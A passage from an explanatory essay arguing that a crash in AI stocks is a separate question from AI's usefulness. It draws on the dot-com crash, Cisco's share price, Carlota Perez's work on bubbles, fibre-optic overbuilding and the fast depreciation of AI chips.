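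The dot-com crash shows even more clearly that the claims are separate. The Nasdaq fell by 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002, while the number of people using the internet kept growing. Pets.com, which sold pet food online at a loss, went out of business, and its investors never got their money back. Cisco sold the equipment that carries internet traffic, and made large profits for most of the next 25 years. But its shares were so overpriced in 2000 that someone who bought them at the peak had to wait until December 2025 for the price to recover.

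A crash in AI shares wouldn't show that AI is useless, or that it will be as important as the railways. According to Fortune (2025), the economist Carlota Perez found that every technological revolution since the late 18th century had a bubble and a crash. Optimists sometimes take comfort from this, but a list of technological revolutions includes only technologies that succeeded. Dutch speculators also drove up the price of tulip bulbs in the 1630s, and the crash that followed left behind no infrastructure.

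AI also differs from the earlier cases in what a crash would leave behind. Telecoms companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, and many went bankrupt. The cable was still good years later, when other companies could buy it cheaply and use it for services such as online video. AI chips lose their value much faster. Minevich expects many data centres to be in financial trouble or underused between 2028 and 2031. A buyer might then get a sound building with a good electricity supply, but the chips inside would be several generations old.

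A crash could also slow the technology down. If share prices fall and lenders become nervous, companies may postpone data centres, which would reduce orders for chips and make the suppliers' shares fall further. Developers would then have less computing power for training new models. A prediction of human-level AI by 2030 that assumes spending will keep rising could be wrong for this reason alone.
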